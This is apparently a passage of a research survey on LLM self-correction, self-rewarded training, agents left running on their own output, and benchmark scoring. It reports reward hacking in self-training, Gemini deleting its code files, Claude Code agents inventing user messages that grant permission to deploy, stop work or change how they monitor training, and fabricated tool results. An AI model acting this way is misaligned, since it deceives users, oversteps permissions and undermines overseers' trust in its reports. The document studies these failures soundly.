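Many reasoning steps have no known correct next state to compare with what the model wrote. Anyone can check whether a model wrote 68 for 17 × 4, but no program computes the state that should follow "an indirect proof looks more promising" or "this objection is not very serious". Researchers can check the final answer, but this does not establish whether such a step was sound, because a model may reach a correct answer after a poor judgement or fail after choosing a sensible method.

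Other results can be checked only by asking someone outside the run. If a model writes "the customer would probably accept a refund" and continues as if the customer had agreed, that step is accurate only if the customer would have agreed, and the model never asked. The same problem arises when the model invents a user message. A text game can test how well a model predicts what happens to an object such as a sink, but it is little guide to how well the model predicts a user's response.

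## Tests of a model judging its own work

When a model in a self-directed loop stops, it has in effect judged its answer to be good enough. A programming agent can stop because its code passes the tests, but in this loop the only check is the model's own judgment. If the model judges badly, it will stop at wrong answers and go back over correct ones, even if its individual steps are sound.

Researchers test how well a model judges its own work by having it answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. They call this intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no outside feedback. The test leaves both answers on record, whereas harmful overthinking within a single reasoning trace often shows up only when researchers force the model to answer early.

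### What a review has to achieve

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and then reviews its work. If it fixes 30 percent of the wrong answers and changes 10 percent of the right ones to wrong ones, it gains 6 correct answers, loses 8 and ends with 78. Its score falls even though it is three times as likely to fix a given wrong answer as to change a given right one to a wrong one.

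In general, if a is the share of right answers before the review, f the share of wrong answers it fixes and s the share of right answers it spoils, the accuracy afterwards is

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)f.

A review leaves accuracy unchanged when a = f/(f + s), where a is the model's accuracy before the review, f is the share of wrong answers it corrects, and s is the share of right answers it makes wrong. With f = 0.3 and s = 0.1, that accuracy is 75 percent. The same review would raise a model from 60 to 66 percent, but it lowers the accuracy of any model that starts above 75. If the rates stay the same, repeated reviews take a model that starts at 80 percent down to 78, 76.8 and 76.1 percent, approaching 75.

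A more accurate model needs a more careful reviewer. If a model is right 80 percent of the time, a reviewer that fixes 30 percent of its errors can make up to 7.5 percent of its right answers wrong before the review lowers accuracy. If the model is right 95 percent of the time, the limit for the same reviewer is about 1.6 percent.

### Early gains that depended on the answer key

Several papers from 2023 reported that self-correction greatly improved reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these experiments had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model reviewed an answer only if it was wrong.

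They repeated the experiments with and without the answer key, using three prompts. The first asked for an answer, the second for a review of that answer, and the third for a new answer based on the review. Each model went through up to two rounds. The tests were GSM8K, HotPotQA (answered from memory) and CommonSenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each. The table gives accuracy in percent.

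| Model | Test | First answer | Review with the key | Two reviews without the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotPotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotPotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

The answer key reduces s to zero because the loop stops as soon as an answer is right, so revisions can't lower the score. On CommonSenseQA, a program that picked at random among the untried options would fix half of the wrong answers in two rounds, raising GPT-3.5's score from 75.8 to 87.9 percent. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7 percent by reviewing its own answers, so the reviews added little beyond the chance to guess again. GPT-4 did worse than such a program would have, mostly because it tended to keep its first answer.

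Without the answer key, the models had to judge for themselves whether to keep an answer, and accuracy fell in every case. These models are far weaker than current ones, and GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per test (100 for HotPotQA). But the flaw in the earlier experiments does not depend on the model. LATS, the tree-search system described earlier, also relied on feedback from its environment about whether each answer was correct.

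Huang and colleagues identified two more sources of apparent improvement. The first was comparing methods that used different numbers of responses. When both methods used nine responses on GSM8K, three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated their answers over two rounds scored 83.0 percent, while a majority vote over independent responses scored 88.2 percent. The second was a poor initial prompt. In a constrained writing task, the review prompt had contained instructions missing from the initial one. When the initial prompt included them, the first responses scored 81.8, and a review lowered the score to 75.1.

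### The case for self-correction

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) replied in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* that the wording of the prompts caused much of the damage. In one example, the model was asked where to find a snake in tall grass and correctly chose a field. When it was then asked to "find problems" with this answer, it remarked that snakes also live in forests and switched to "tropical forest". It kept the field when a neutral prompt asked it to verify the answer.

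They also recommended a temperature of zero, so that the model always gives the verdict to which it assigns the higher probability. This doesn't help if that verdict is wrong.

With neutral prompts at temperature zero, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.92 to 76.49 percent when it gave its reasons before its verdict, and to 76.00 percent when it gave the verdict first. If the test used the same 1,221 questions as before, as its settings suggest, those gains are seven questions and one question. When the first answer had come without an explanation, giving the verdict first lowered the score by about seven questions. The paper is therefore convincing evidence that bad prompts caused much of the collapse in accuracy on this test, but weak evidence that having the model review its answers improves them.

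Prompt wording and temperature cannot explain every loss in accuracy. In the 2023 experiments, Llama-2 ran at temperature zero. When the prompt simply asked it to verify its answer, its GSM8K accuracy still fell from 62 percent to 58 percent after one round and to 41.5 percent after two.

### Which tasks benefit

Results for newer models vary more. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models at temperature zero and counted how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Self-correction helped most clearly on SAT, a logic problem in which the model must make each variable true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. Finding a solution can be hard, but the model can check one just by finding a true item in each clause.

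The other tests in the table are BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The third and fourth columns are the rates f and s, calculated from the recorded changes.

| Test | Model | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 75.6%, 93.6% |
| SAT | Mistral Large 2512 | 50% | 6% | 34.6%, 65.0% |
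| BBEH, open-ended | DeepSeek V3.1 | 22% | 7% | 35.3%, 47.0% |
| BBEH, open-ended | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 9% | 0.5% | 80.9%, 82.3% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 38% | 35.0%, 34.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 77% | 11.0%, 13.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the strongest model in the table, fixed few errors but almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one, so its accuracy still rose. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned most of its right answers on Humanity's Last Exam, but its accuracy still appeared to rise because it had so few right answers to lose. That gain was not statistically significant. A model's accuracy can therefore rise even when it reviews its own answers very poorly.

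Gains on the BBEH tasks were larger where two other language models had rated the answers easier to verify. Over-revision was worst in Codenames, a word-association game with many reasonable moves. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99 percent of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

These results show that intrinsic self-correction can work with fairly recent models, although stronger ones have appeared since. They do not establish that a review is the best use of the extra computation, because the baseline is a single answer rather than a majority vote over several.

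### Rewriting the task, and combining reviews with votes

*Beyond Output Critique* (Rahmani, Wan and colleagues, 2026) proposes having the model examine the problem before it revises its answer. The model writes a template listing the variables, constraints and type of problem, then uses it to produce a new answer. The researchers call this task distillation. One test was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24.

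GPT-4o-mini initially answered 38.8 percent of the problems correctly. After an ordinary critique, it fixed wrong answers on 11.2 percent of all the problems but changed right answers to wrong ones on 24.5 percent, which lowered its accuracy to 25.5 percent. With task distillation, it fixed 51.0 percent and spoiled 2.0 percent, which raised its accuracy to 87.8 percent. DeepSeek-R1 started at 84.7 percent. The critique lowered its accuracy to 52.0 percent, while task distillation raised it to 85.7 percent, a gain of one correct answer among what appear to be 98 problems. For the stronger model, task distillation mainly avoided the errors that the critique introduced.

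Some of the gain may come from a better description of the task rather than a better judgement of the first answer. The models in this test date from 2024 and early 2025. With one of the competing methods, o3-mini's score fell from 86.7 percent to zero, which looks more like a formatting failure than 85 separate misjudgements.

*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that samples eight solutions, puts each through four rounds of rewriting, critique and correction, and takes the most common final answer. If reviews spoil a few of the solutions, the vote can still produce the right answer. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0 percent with this system, compared with 29.4 percent for an ordinary vote over eight solutions. The stronger Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 81.6 percent, compared with 79.0 percent for the ordinary vote.

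The comparison is unequal because each refined solution takes 13 model calls, for a total of 104 against eight. Bilal and colleagues argue that more sampling brings diminishing returns, since 32 solutions to an AIME problem fell into only about 2.5 distinct groups on average, but they did not compare their method with a vote that used the same amount of computation. Judgement of errors also explains only a small part of the gain, since the 1.5B model still reached 55.6 percent without the explicit critique. The models tested were all small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

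### Models that abandon correct answers

A review is especially risky if a plausible argument is enough to talk a model out of a right answer. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, measured this directly:

1. They instructed a model to write an argument, one to ten sentences long, for a wrong option in a multiple-choice question.
2. In a new session, the model answered the question without seeing the argument.
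3. If the answer was right, they showed it the argument and asked again. In one version they presented the argument without a source, and in another they told the model that it had written the argument itself.

The 2,052 questions came from MMLU, a test of 57 academic and professional subjects. The table gives the percentage of right answers that the models abandoned.

| Model | No source given | Labelled as the model's own |
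|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3 | 97.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3 | 54.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4 | 30.4 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5 | 20.3 |

The larger Qwen models kept their answers more often, but size did not predict this across families, since Llama-3.3-70B changed its answers far more often than the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. The length of the argument made little difference on average. The label raised the rate for every model, which matters for a self-directed loop, where the model rereads only its own text. As with the self-conditioning effect, the model's own text influenced what it wrote next.

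The researchers switched off reasoning modes, so the rates may differ for models that reason before answering again. They also made the models write arguments for wrong options, whereas a spontaneous review might endorse the original answer. The test measures only how often right answers change, so a model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score even though it would never correct a wrong one.

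### Training on the model's own verdicts

Self-judgement can also replace outside reward during training. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each mathematics problem. The most common answer served as the label, and every solution that reached it earned a reward of 1, whether or not that answer was correct.

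At first, this worked about as well as training with the true answers. On two of three training sets, the model matched the best accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning and roughly doubled the original model's score on separate test problems. On DAPO, the third and harder set, which has 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, even as the reward kept rising. A similar collapse occurred on one of the other sets when training ran longer.

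After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this is an ideal strategy for the reward they set. If all 32 solutions end in the same number, they all agree with the majority and earn full reward, whatever the question.

The same reward can also entrench an error on a single question. Suppose 60 percent of a model's solutions to 17 × 24 end in 418 and the rest in the correct answer, 408. If each update doubles the odds of the majority answer, the share ending in 418 rises to 75, 86 and then 92 percent. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that under idealised conditions this share approaches 100 percent, provided the majority answer stays the same. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar result.

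### Why wrong labels can still help at first

The model improves even on problems it had not trained on, which would be hard to explain if training only strengthened existing answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) attributes this to how an update combines many problems. The true answers push the model's parameters partly in a common direction, while wrong majority answers push them in unrelated directions. Over 256 problems, the common part grows 256-fold, but the unrelated errors grow only about 16-fold, the square root of 256.

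In one experiment, researchers corrupted the true rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. When they reversed about 20 percent of the rewards at random, the expected update still pointed in the right direction, with a cosine of about 1 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). When they reversed the same share by a common rule based on length, the cosine fell to 0.29. At 31 percent, the rule made the update point slightly the wrong way. The direction of the update therefore depends more on how much the errors have in common than on how many there are.

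This suggests an explanation for the later collapse, although Wilson and colleagues did not study it. A model can make the error of giving one fixed answer on every problem, so the updates that encourage this error add up. Their own runs were short. After 20 steps with Qwen3-4B-Base, the accuracy of a 64-answer vote on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7 to 77.2 percent with majority rewards and to 84.5 percent with rewards based on the true answers.

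### Confidence as a reward

Other methods reward a model for being confident in the tokens it writes. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on programming problems with four versions of this reward. The best version reached 16.6 percent on LiveCodeBench after 30 steps, compared with 15.4 percent after 100 steps of training with real tests. All four then levelled off or declined, and one had fallen to 9.3 percent by step 200.

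Between steps 10 and 100, the average response shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, while the model trained with real tests still wrote about 5,300. In effect, the model learned from the reward to stop too soon. All four versions of the reward averaged confidence over the response, so being shorter did not in itself raise the score. Responses probably shrank because exploring alternatives involves many uncertain tokens, and leaving them out raises the average.

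How training fails depends on the reward. He et al. compared five methods on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Multiplying the token probabilities favoured short answers, while rewards based on low entropy led to repetition. Majority voting declined more slowly, but even with the most stable settings the researchers found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

### What delays or prevents the collapse

The results depend on the starting model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), majority voting remained stable on mathematics for a small model specialised in the subject, but it failed for a general Qwen model on science and a Llama model on mathematics. All the training results here come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they are poor evidence of how far the largest current models could get with the same methods.

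Training is less likely to collapse when the training set is small. In He and colleagues' experiments, it collapsed with 512 or more problems but not with 32 or 128. With few problems, the model soon gives the same answer to each one in every attempt. All attempts then earn the same reward, and because training compares each attempt with the group's average, there is nothing left to reinforce. Training on 32 problems improved results on other tests even when the problems were chosen because the majority answer was wrong.

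Shafayat and colleagues also delayed the collapse by training only on the easiest third of DAPO, and prevented it by stopping early with the help of a small set of known answers. Training on fixed labels from the original model was also stable and reached similar accuracy. However, Wilson and colleagues found that such labels soon provide much less of the useful update than fresh votes do. Both findings can hold if fixed labels slow learning somewhat but keep the target from drifting. *Co-rewarding* (2025) uses fresh votes but takes them across differently worded versions of each question. Its voting accuracy held steady, while that of ordinary majority voting fell sharply.

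As with reviews, self-judgement worked best in training when answers were easy to check. He et al. had models solve Countdown puzzles and then judge whether each expression reached the target. With its own verdicts as the reward, Qwen3-1.7B, which had already been trained to follow instructions, improved from just over 60 percent to more than 80 percent. Its base version improved with only one of the two checking prompts they tried.

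## Models observed running on their own output

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the task and usually knew the right answer. A model that runs for a long time can also fail in ways that no one thought to test. Evidence of these failures comes from researchers who left models running and recorded what they did, and from users who noticed odd output.

### Six models with no task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each with a prompt that said they had "no external task" and could do what they wanted. Each run had ten cycles:

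1. The model received all its earlier messages and reasoning.
2. It could use a memory store that lasted for the whole run, or write to a human operator, who normally replied only when asked.
3. It ended the cycle with a private note to itself, and code immediately started the next cycle.

The code also warned the model if its reflections became too similar from cycle to cycle, but this rarely happened within ten cycles.

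Szeider identified three patterns. In some runs the model carried out projects, in some it tested its own behaviour, and in some it developed theories about its own nature. The table gives the number of runs of each kind.

| Model | Projects | Tests of its own behaviour | Theories of its own nature | Messages to the operator per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
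| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |

Three of the six models followed the same pattern every time. If runs fell into the patterns at random, in the same overall proportions, at least three models would be this consistent only about 3 percent of the time. The low temperatures, between 0 and 0.2, may have made the runs more alike, although Grok 4 ran at temperature 0 and still followed a different pattern each time. Szeider derived the patterns from the same 18 runs, so the differences between models need confirmation on new runs.

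The o3 runs came closest to a self-directed loop, because the model rarely wrote to the operator. In one of them, it studied how ants find routes and proposed a "negative pheromone" that would steer simulated ants away from bad paths. It derived equations and wrote a Python program to test the idea. It had no tool for running code, so in the last cycle it worked through the program in its own text. It predicted that its method would fail far less often than the standard one and listed four bugs in the program.

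The list of bugs is the more useful result because anyone can check it against the code. The prediction about the method is still a hypothesis, since no simulation took place.

A model needs no outside help to check a claim about what it will write or do. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would start the next cycle by messaging the operator, but the record of the run shows that it started by reading its memory. The model then explained that it had "felt a strong internal pull" to consult its notes, which the record cannot confirm. For its next test, it predicted only the general type of action, which is easier to get right.

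The operator's replies also shaped some runs. Claude Opus 4.1 connected Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern the limits of formal proof, to its own nature. When the operator challenged this, the model conceded that the connection was not rigorous and turned to scientific theories.

After the tenth cycle, Szeider had each model continue from every history, including other models' histories, and rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (comparable to a human's). Grok 4's ratings averaged 1.0 after its own histories and 9.3 after Claude Sonnet 4's. For o3, the averages were 1.0 and 5.3. Such ratings are poor evidence about experience, but they show that a history, even one written by another model, can strongly change what a model writes about itself.

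### Real feedback but repeated tasks

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave Qwen3-4B real tools for running code and reading and writing files, and let it set its own tasks. Its working context was cleared after each run, so it could remember earlier runs only through what it had written to a file.

The agent solved its own tasks well but often chose them badly. It sometimes failed to record a finished task and then set itself the same task again. When prompted to explore, it often got stuck rereading the same files. Over several runs without supervision, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a palindrome checker and several programs that test for square or perfect numbers. Nachkov and colleagues note that such exercises are common in training data.

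Tools do not prevent loops in the parts of a run that the model still controls alone. For example, running a calculator that the agent built can show whether it works, but not whether the agent had already built one. The agent's tasks were most varied when the researchers encouraged it to record each task with its action and outcome. They report no counts, so how often the agent repeated itself is unknown.

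### Loops that settle and loops that wander

Repeated tasks are easy to recognise, but a run can also go round in circles while its wording keeps changing. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, proposes a way to measure this. In the simplest kind of loop, code inserts a text into a fixed prompt, the model writes a new text, and the new text takes the place of the old one. If aₜ is the text after t steps, then

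aₜ₊₁ = F(aₜ),

where F stands for the prompt and the model together.

Tacheny converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares texts using a similarity score adjusted to match human ratings. Consecutive texts form a cluster if each has a similarity of at least 0.8 to the one before and all stay within a set distance, ρ, of the cluster's centre. Tacheny allows up to two violations in a row. A loop is contractive if it eventually stays in one cluster, oscillatory if it moves back and forth among several, and exploratory if it never settles.

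Tacheny ran an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in two loops with different prompts. In one, Tacheny asked the model for a slightly more fluent sentence with exactly the same meaning. In the other, Tacheny asked it to summarise the text and then negate its main idea in an abstract way. Both loops started with a sentence about how music connects people and ran for 50 steps.

| Measure | Rewriting | Negating |
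|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the previous text | 0.82 to 0.95 | Mostly 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Similarity to the first text | About 0.75 | Mostly below 0.2 |
| Clusters with ρ = 0.2 | 2 | None |

With ρ = 0.2, the rewriting loop moved into the second of two clusters after about 20 steps and stayed there. However, the number of clusters depends on ρ, with five at 0.1 and one at 0.3. At 0.2, the method also excluded 15 of the 49 steps in the two clusters as outliers when it measured the spread, so the loop was less settled than the clusters suggest.

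The result is also not very surprising, because one prompt asked for small changes and the other for reversals. The experiment confirms that the measures can distinguish two very different loops, but it provides little evidence about self-directed reasoning, where the model chooses its next operation and can read everything it has written so far. Tacheny used only one model and one starting sentence, and neither loop oscillated.

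A contractive loop can also settle on a mistake. A model that keeps rewording the sentence "17 × 24 is 418" would stay in one cluster and never reach the correct answer, 408.

### Gemini's repeated self-reproach

In the best-known case from ordinary use, Google's Gemini could not fix a programming problem during a session that a user posted in June 2025. The model wrote "The code is cursed, the test is cursed, and I am a fool" (New York Post, *Google Gemini Glitch Makes chatbot Call Itself a Failure*, 2025). It then deleted the code files it had created (Engadget, *Google is fixing a bug*, 2025).

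In July, another user left Gemini working alone in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The model called itself a disgrace to its profession, then to its family, its species, the planet and eventually "all possible and impossible universes". PC Gamer reports that it repeated one phrase 86 times. At first each new item was broader than the last, so the text was already repeating one idea before it began repeating the same words. Duan and colleagues found the same order in their experiments.

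Logan Kilpatrick, a Google product manager, replied on 7 August 2025 that this was an "annoying infinite looping bug" and that the company was working on a fix. Citing the news site Ars Technica, Digital Watch's *Google works to curb Gemini's endless self-criticism* adds that the problem affected less than 1 percent of Gemini traffic and that Google had already released updates. That figure is only an upper limit, so in a service with ten million conversations a day, the number affected could be anywhere from nine to 90,000.

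The word "bug" also does not specify whether the cause was the model or the software around it. News reports add little and disagree about the July task. PC Gamer describes failed attempts to fix a coding project, while the New York Post describes a request for help with building a new computer.

A later experiment supports the view that training can cause such spirals. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models unsolvable number puzzles and other questions, then repeatedly rejected their answers. Another model scored the distress expressed in each response from 0 to 10. Over 70 percent of eight-turn conversations with Google's open Gemma-3-27B reached a score of 5 or more. The rate was below 1 percent for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemini 2.5 Flash also produced spirals of self-criticism, though its text stayed coherent.

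The rejections drove much of this, as Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 in the first turn to 5.5 in the eighth. To see what models would do without new rejections, Soligo and colleagues took responses in which Gemma had expressed strong distress and kept only the first 20 tokens, which were still neutral. They paraphrased these openings and had several models continue them. Gemma's chat version expressed strong distress in 6 percent of continuations, and its base version, the model before chatbot training, did so in 2 percent. The chat versions of Qwen and OLMo never did.

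Further training on 280 pairs of calm and distressed responses cut Gemma's rate of strong distress from 35 to 0.3 percent across the tests. This is good evidence that the tendency was in Gemma's weights. Gemini is a related model, but its failures in 2025 may have had additional causes.

### Messages in the user's name

In 2026, users reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was writing messages as if it were the user and then obeying them. Dwyer (2026), in *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, describes two cases from late January. In the first, he asked the agent to preview an article and list its five worst errors. It listed five typos, wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." and then published the article with the typos. When Dwyer asked about this, it replied that he had written the message.

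In the second case, the agent had found only some of the flight prices Dwyer wanted and asked whether to search again. It answered its own question with "That's enough, thanks!" and added that the user would check the missing routes himself.

This is the clearest example of a model supplying the environment's part. The chat program marks whose turn it is, so the boundary between step and result is clear, unlike in a calculation within a reasoning trace. In the earlier notation, the question to the user is the step a, and the reply is the result o, which the model supplied here although the user should have.

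The answer to 17 × 24 follows from the question, but nothing in Dwyer's session established whether he had made the typos on purpose or wanted the article published. The message the model invented contained a false fact and gave it permission. In the message about flights, the model also decided whether to stop. Once such a message is in the context, the model treats its own guess as information from someone who knows, as in the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described.

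Other users soon reported similar cases. *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, a post by two people on the forum LessWrong, describes agents that periodically checked on the training of other models. Between checks, an agent would write itself a message labeled as coming from a human. Some of these messages asked it to change how it monitored the training, and it did. The two had seen this with Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

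One reader worried that a model might invent permission to skip a difficult test, which would let it avoid work and still appear obedient. The typo and flight cases fit this pattern, since both messages excused the agent from further work. But in another case from the same discussion, the invented user message asked for more work: saving the changes and updating a settings file. When the real user objected, the agent said it would disregard the message and had changed nothing. A few conflicting cases are weak evidence of any such motive.

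### Model or software?

A message like this could arise in two ways, which can look the same on screen. The model might fail to end its turn and continue with what a user would plausibly write next, or the harness might take text from somewhere else, such as the model's reasoning or an internal notice, and label it as the user's.

In *Claude mixes up who said what*, Dwyer (2026) first blamed the harness for the mix-up, because mislabelled messages would explain why the model was so sure the user had sent them. In an update, he noted that readers doubted this because people had seen similar behaviour with other programs and models, including on the ChatGPT website. The behaviour also seemed more common when a conversation approached the context limit.

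Software can cause faults that look like this. *Raw xml pre-filled message after /loop*, a thread on Cursor's support forum, describes an internal notice about a finished task appearing in a user's input box. Anthropic has described software faults in Claude Code in spring 2026, including one that lost reasoning history and made the agent repeat itself. These cases make it plausible that a software fault in Claude Code produced the invented messages, but they do not establish it.

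The clearest confirmation comes from another Cursor thread, *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* (2026). An agent running on Opus 4.7 had offered its user options A, B and C. A message then appeared that read "I choose B" in Chinese, with a date and time, and the agent acted on it. Cursor's staff confirmed two faults:

- The program sometimes told the model that its reply had been interrupted and asked it to continue, although the reply was complete.
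- The model sometimes wrote the tags that mark a user's message, and the program did not neutralise them, so the text could look like a real message.

Together these faults created a loop that consumed part of the customer's usage quota. Staff later said that the first fault was much less common in newer versions, but that they were still tracking the second.

Bolt, an AI app builder, reported in an incident notice that Opus 4.7 sometimes wrote comments in the style of system messages about whether harmless code was "malicious", and sometimes stopped working as a result. The company called this a formatting issue in the model's output.

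The model is therefore at least part of the cause in some products. The best evidence for the Claude Code cases would be a complete record of what the harness sent to the model and what the model returned. If the returned text contains the invented message, the model wrote it.

Research confirms that open models can write a plausible user's reply. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) had each of 11 models answer a question, then inserted the marker that opens a user's turn and had the same model continue. Another language model judged whether the new text was a genuine reaction to the answer. At temperature 0, the text usually wasn't a genuine reaction and often just repeated the original question. At temperature 1, Qwen3.5-27B wrote a genuine reaction to 22 percent of its answers to grade-school mathematics problems and 36 percent of its answers to graduate-level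 science questions.

Models that are better at solving problems are not more likely to react to an answer as a user would. Among the Qwen3.5 models, accuracy on the grade-school problems rises from about 41 percent for the smallest to 96.8 percent for the largest, but the rate of genuine reactions at temperature 0 stays close to zero. Models reacted more often when the researchers ended the answer with a question. For example, after a poem followed by "What do you think?", one model wrote as the user that the poem was great but too short.

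Several of the reported cases fit this result. The invented replies about the flights, option B and saving changes all came after the agent had asked a question or offered a choice. The experiment cannot explain why an agent would begin the user's turn, because the researchers inserted the marker themselves.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models rely more on how a text sounds than on its label to identify who wrote it. This may help explain why the agent later insisted that the message was the user's.

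### When a tool returns nothing

An agent with tools can also invent results when a tool fails to respond. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (yurukusa, 2026) collects user reports of this. Claude Code can run several commands at once, and if one fails, it may cancel the others. The model then receives an empty result or a short cancellation notice. According to the reports, Opus 4.8 sometimes carried on as if the cancelled commands had succeeded and described output that no command had produced. In one report, it also invented an instruction from the user.

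These reports need some caution because their author sells a handbook about this kind of failure. If they are accurate, an agent can slip into a self-directed loop without any change in its set-up, because the model substitutes its own prediction for a missing result. A program could reduce the risk by stating clearly when a command did not run and by checking that any file the model reports writing exists.

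### Why reports do not give rates

Users post about failures they notice, and they notice harmful ones most. Discussing his own case, Dwyer suggests that people may see the problem only when the agent gives itself permission to do something bad. If the agent invents a "yes, continue" that matches what the user wanted, the user could easily miss it.

The number of posts is also a poor guide to how common a fault is. If one session in 100,000 goes wrong and a service runs a million sessions a day, ten people a day could post a striking screenshot. A fault that is 100 times as common but harder to notice might produce fewer posts. Few people post about sessions in which nothing unusual happened, so posts alone don't show what share of sessions go wrong.

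The reports also rarely allow a comparison. To find out whether long conversations cause models to invent messages, for instance, researchers would need to know how many equally long conversations contained no invented messages.

Dwyer is unusual in mentioning how much went well. He had run Claude and other agents with few restrictions since about June 2025, including on some less important production servers. Apart from the invented messages, he recalled only two mishaps in those months: a backup file deleted too early and a deployment to the wrong project. He quickly reversed both. He did not count the sessions, so even his account gives no failure rate.

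## What common evaluations do not record

Unlike user reports, benchmarks give failure rates, but most of them record only whether the final answer was right.

### From a run to a score

A typical reasoning benchmark is a fixed list of questions with an answer key. Testers choose a prompt, a temperature and a token cap, and the model answers each question. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026), a comparison of four open models, a program extracts the final answer and gives it 1 for an exact match with the key within the cap and 0 for anything else.

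A score of zero can result from a wrong answer, an endless loop or a sound solution that needed another 500 tokens to finish. A correct answer earns full credit even if the trace contains errors that cancel out, or if the model used most of its tokens rechecking a result it already had.

Suppose two models each solve 80 of 100 problems, using 8,000 tokens per solved problem. The first also uses 8,000 tokens on each of its 20 failures and ends with a wrong answer. The second runs to a cap of 32,000 tokens on each failure. Both score 80 percent, but the first uses 800,000 tokens in total and the second uses 1,280,000. A higher cap could help only the second model, because the first always stopped by itself, and it would not help the second if its unfinished runs were stuck in loops that would never end.

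### How the token cap changes the score

*The Coupling Tax* (2026) separates the two parts of such a score. If ρ is the share of runs that hit the cap, α the accuracy of finished runs and β the accuracy of unfinished ones, the score is

(1 − ρ)α + ρβ.

When runs on GSM8K were capped at 512 tokens, those that finished were right 99.0 percent of the time and those that hit the cap were right 31.8 percent of the time. At those accuracies, a model would score 82 percent if a quarter of its runs hit the cap and 65 percent if half did. The 99.0 percent figure is not an estimate of the score without a cap, because problems a model finishes quickly tend to be easy.

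Capping the length of a model's output can roughly halve its score. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B averaged 62.4 percent on four benchmarks with a cap of about 8,000 tokens. With a cap of 2,048, 93.3 percent of its runs hit the limit and the average fell to 31.9 percent. Versions of the model trained to write shorter traces used about 2,000 tokens and scored 61.0 and 62.3 percent. The low score under the tighter cap therefore came from cutting traces off, since the model could learn to solve most of the same problems in about that many tokens.

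A token cap can also distort comparisons between models. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), Phi-4-reasoning scored 72.2 percent with about 6,066 tokens per answer, and 53.5 percent with a cap of 1,024. The ordinary Phi-4 scored 78.9 percent with about 379 tokens per answer. If the cap leaves Phi-4's score unchanged, the gap grows from about 7 to 25 points. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, a cap of 4,096 tokens cut off Qwen-3 32B on 59.7 percent of GPQA questions but LLaMA-3.3 70B on 0.5 percent.

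That paper reports three scores for each model: one for all questions, one for those the model finished, and one for those that all four models finished. The third score compares the models on identical questions, but those questions are probably easier than the full set.

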